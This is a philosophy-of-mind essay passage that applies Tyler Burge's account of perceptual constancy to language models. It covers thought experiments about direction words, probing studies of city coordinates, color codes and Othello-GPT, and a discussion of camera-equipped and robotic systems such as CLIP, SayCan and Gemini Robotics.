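Suppose researchers find an internal feature of a language model that is active for "the barn is red", for a paraphrase and for the same sentence in French and Chinese. The tokens differ, so the feature is invariant across wordings and languages rather than a response to particular words. But it might track only the sentences' shared meaning. Burge's criterion requires a state to track a property of the environment, so we need cases in which the meaning or the environment changes without the other.

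Directions offer such a case. Anna and Ben stand next to each other in a room. Anna faces north and writes that the window is on her left. Ben faces south and writes that it is on his right. The sentences differ in meaning, but both put the window to the west. If Ben had written "on my left" instead, his description would have matched Anna's, but the window would have been to the east. A feature that tracks the window's direction has to stay the same across the first pair of descriptions, although they differ, and change across the second pair, although they match. A feature that is merely insensitive to wording would fail this test.

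A model that passed would be separating the layout of the room from the writer's point of view, which resembles objectification. It still wouldn't have a *perceptual* constancy, because Burge defines perceptual constancies in terms of sensory registration, and the window affects the model only because Anna and Ben saw it. The calculation also involves no guess about the environment, since the direction follows from what they wrote.

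The text could be the same if Anna were lying, mistaken or writing a novel, so a model that infers the room from the description is guessing. Text therefore has its own underdetermination problem. A model that treated the window as real would have to rely on something like the assumption that people who write this way usually report what they see, and it would make characteristic mistakes about convincing liars. This assumption is the best analogy to a formation law in a text model, but human readers also depend on such assumptions, and nobody calls their knowledge of distant events perception.

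### Colors, cities and game boards

Researchers have looked for traces of the world's structure in text models. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates of cities and the borders between countries from several models' internal states. Their results were better than chance for every model and better still for larger ones. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few color names with their screen codes, such as red with (255, 0, 0), and prompted it for the codes of other colors. GPT-3 did well, and it could also learn direction words for a small grid made of text characters, even when the researchers rotated the grid. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite these experiments as evidence that patterns in language partly mirror the structure of the things people write about.

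These models are old, but larger ones would still face the main difficulty, which is that structure alone doesn't determine what a state represents. Suppose four points in a ring stand for north, east, south and west. If we shift every label by one place, so that the point for north now stands for east, the relations between neighbors stay the same, so we can't tell from the ring alone which labeling is right. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and say that what a state represents also depends on causes and history. In Patel and Pavlick's experiments, examples in the prompt helped the model map words to codes, but those examples were also text.

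A language model's internal state that reveals a city's coordinates is not a perceptual constancy. The model has probably learned that people mention nearby cities together. Its state for Paris may be much the same in a recipe and a war memoir, but that could be because both use the name "Paris".

Models trained on board games provide a stronger case. Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Researchers could recover the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and Coelho Mollo and Millière report that in models of this kind the encoded positions affect the next move. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and lists that end in the same move can lead to very different positions. An internal state that tracks the board must therefore stay the same across some differences between lists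 and change with others. The processing is also specific to the rules of Othello.

The list of moves completely determines the Othello position, so the model resembles the ant that adds up its steps. Burge calls that computation without representation when no perception is involved. A defender of the model could answer that an Othello position is more like a number than like a physical object such as the ant's nest. The game doesn't need a physical board, so perhaps perception is the wrong standard and Burge's remarks about mathematics apply instead. The defender would then have to show that the model has something like beliefs about the position, and tracking the position isn't enough to show that.

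### Adding a camera or a body

Adding pictures to a language model doesn't automatically solve the grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick, but it would have only recordings of other people's encounters with the world. Burge could add that even a perfect record of the light on someone's retina is a record of proximal stimulation.

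Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a text-only chatbot trained with human feedback is a better candidate for referential grounding than CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. They see nothing in CLIP's training that would give it a function involving the world beyond its data. Burge's criterion may reverse this order. CLIP could in principle have perceptual constancies because its images vary with lighting, distance and viewpoint, whereas the chatbot has no sensory input.

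A body makes a difference only if it affects the internal states that are supposed to represent the world. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model turned the request "bring me an apple" into steps such as finding the apple and picking it up, which other parts of the robot carried out. The language model's weights did not change when the robot dropped the apple. Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, body positions and movements together. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot act successfully. Burge would still ask, as he would of any robot, whether those states keep tracking the apple when its image changes.

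Chalmers thinks cameras might also matter because a model that got sensory experience from images might fully possess the concept of red, but he doubts that we know whether any model has experiences. This uncertainty matters less on Burge's view. He says in the interview that two people could both perceive a fire engine as red even if their experiences differed in quality, because patterns of causal relations to the environment determine which color they perceive. A machine with color constancy might therefore represent red surfaces whether or not it experiences anything.

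A language model connected to a camera might still produce sentences that don't depend on the camera's input. Even if its image encoder had good color constancy, the model could describe a fire engine as red because fire engines in its training text usually were. To test this, researchers could show it a green fire engine in several kinds of lighting, with a caption that describes it as red, and ask for the color of the paint. If the model outputs "red", they could check whether the encoder had represented the paint as green.
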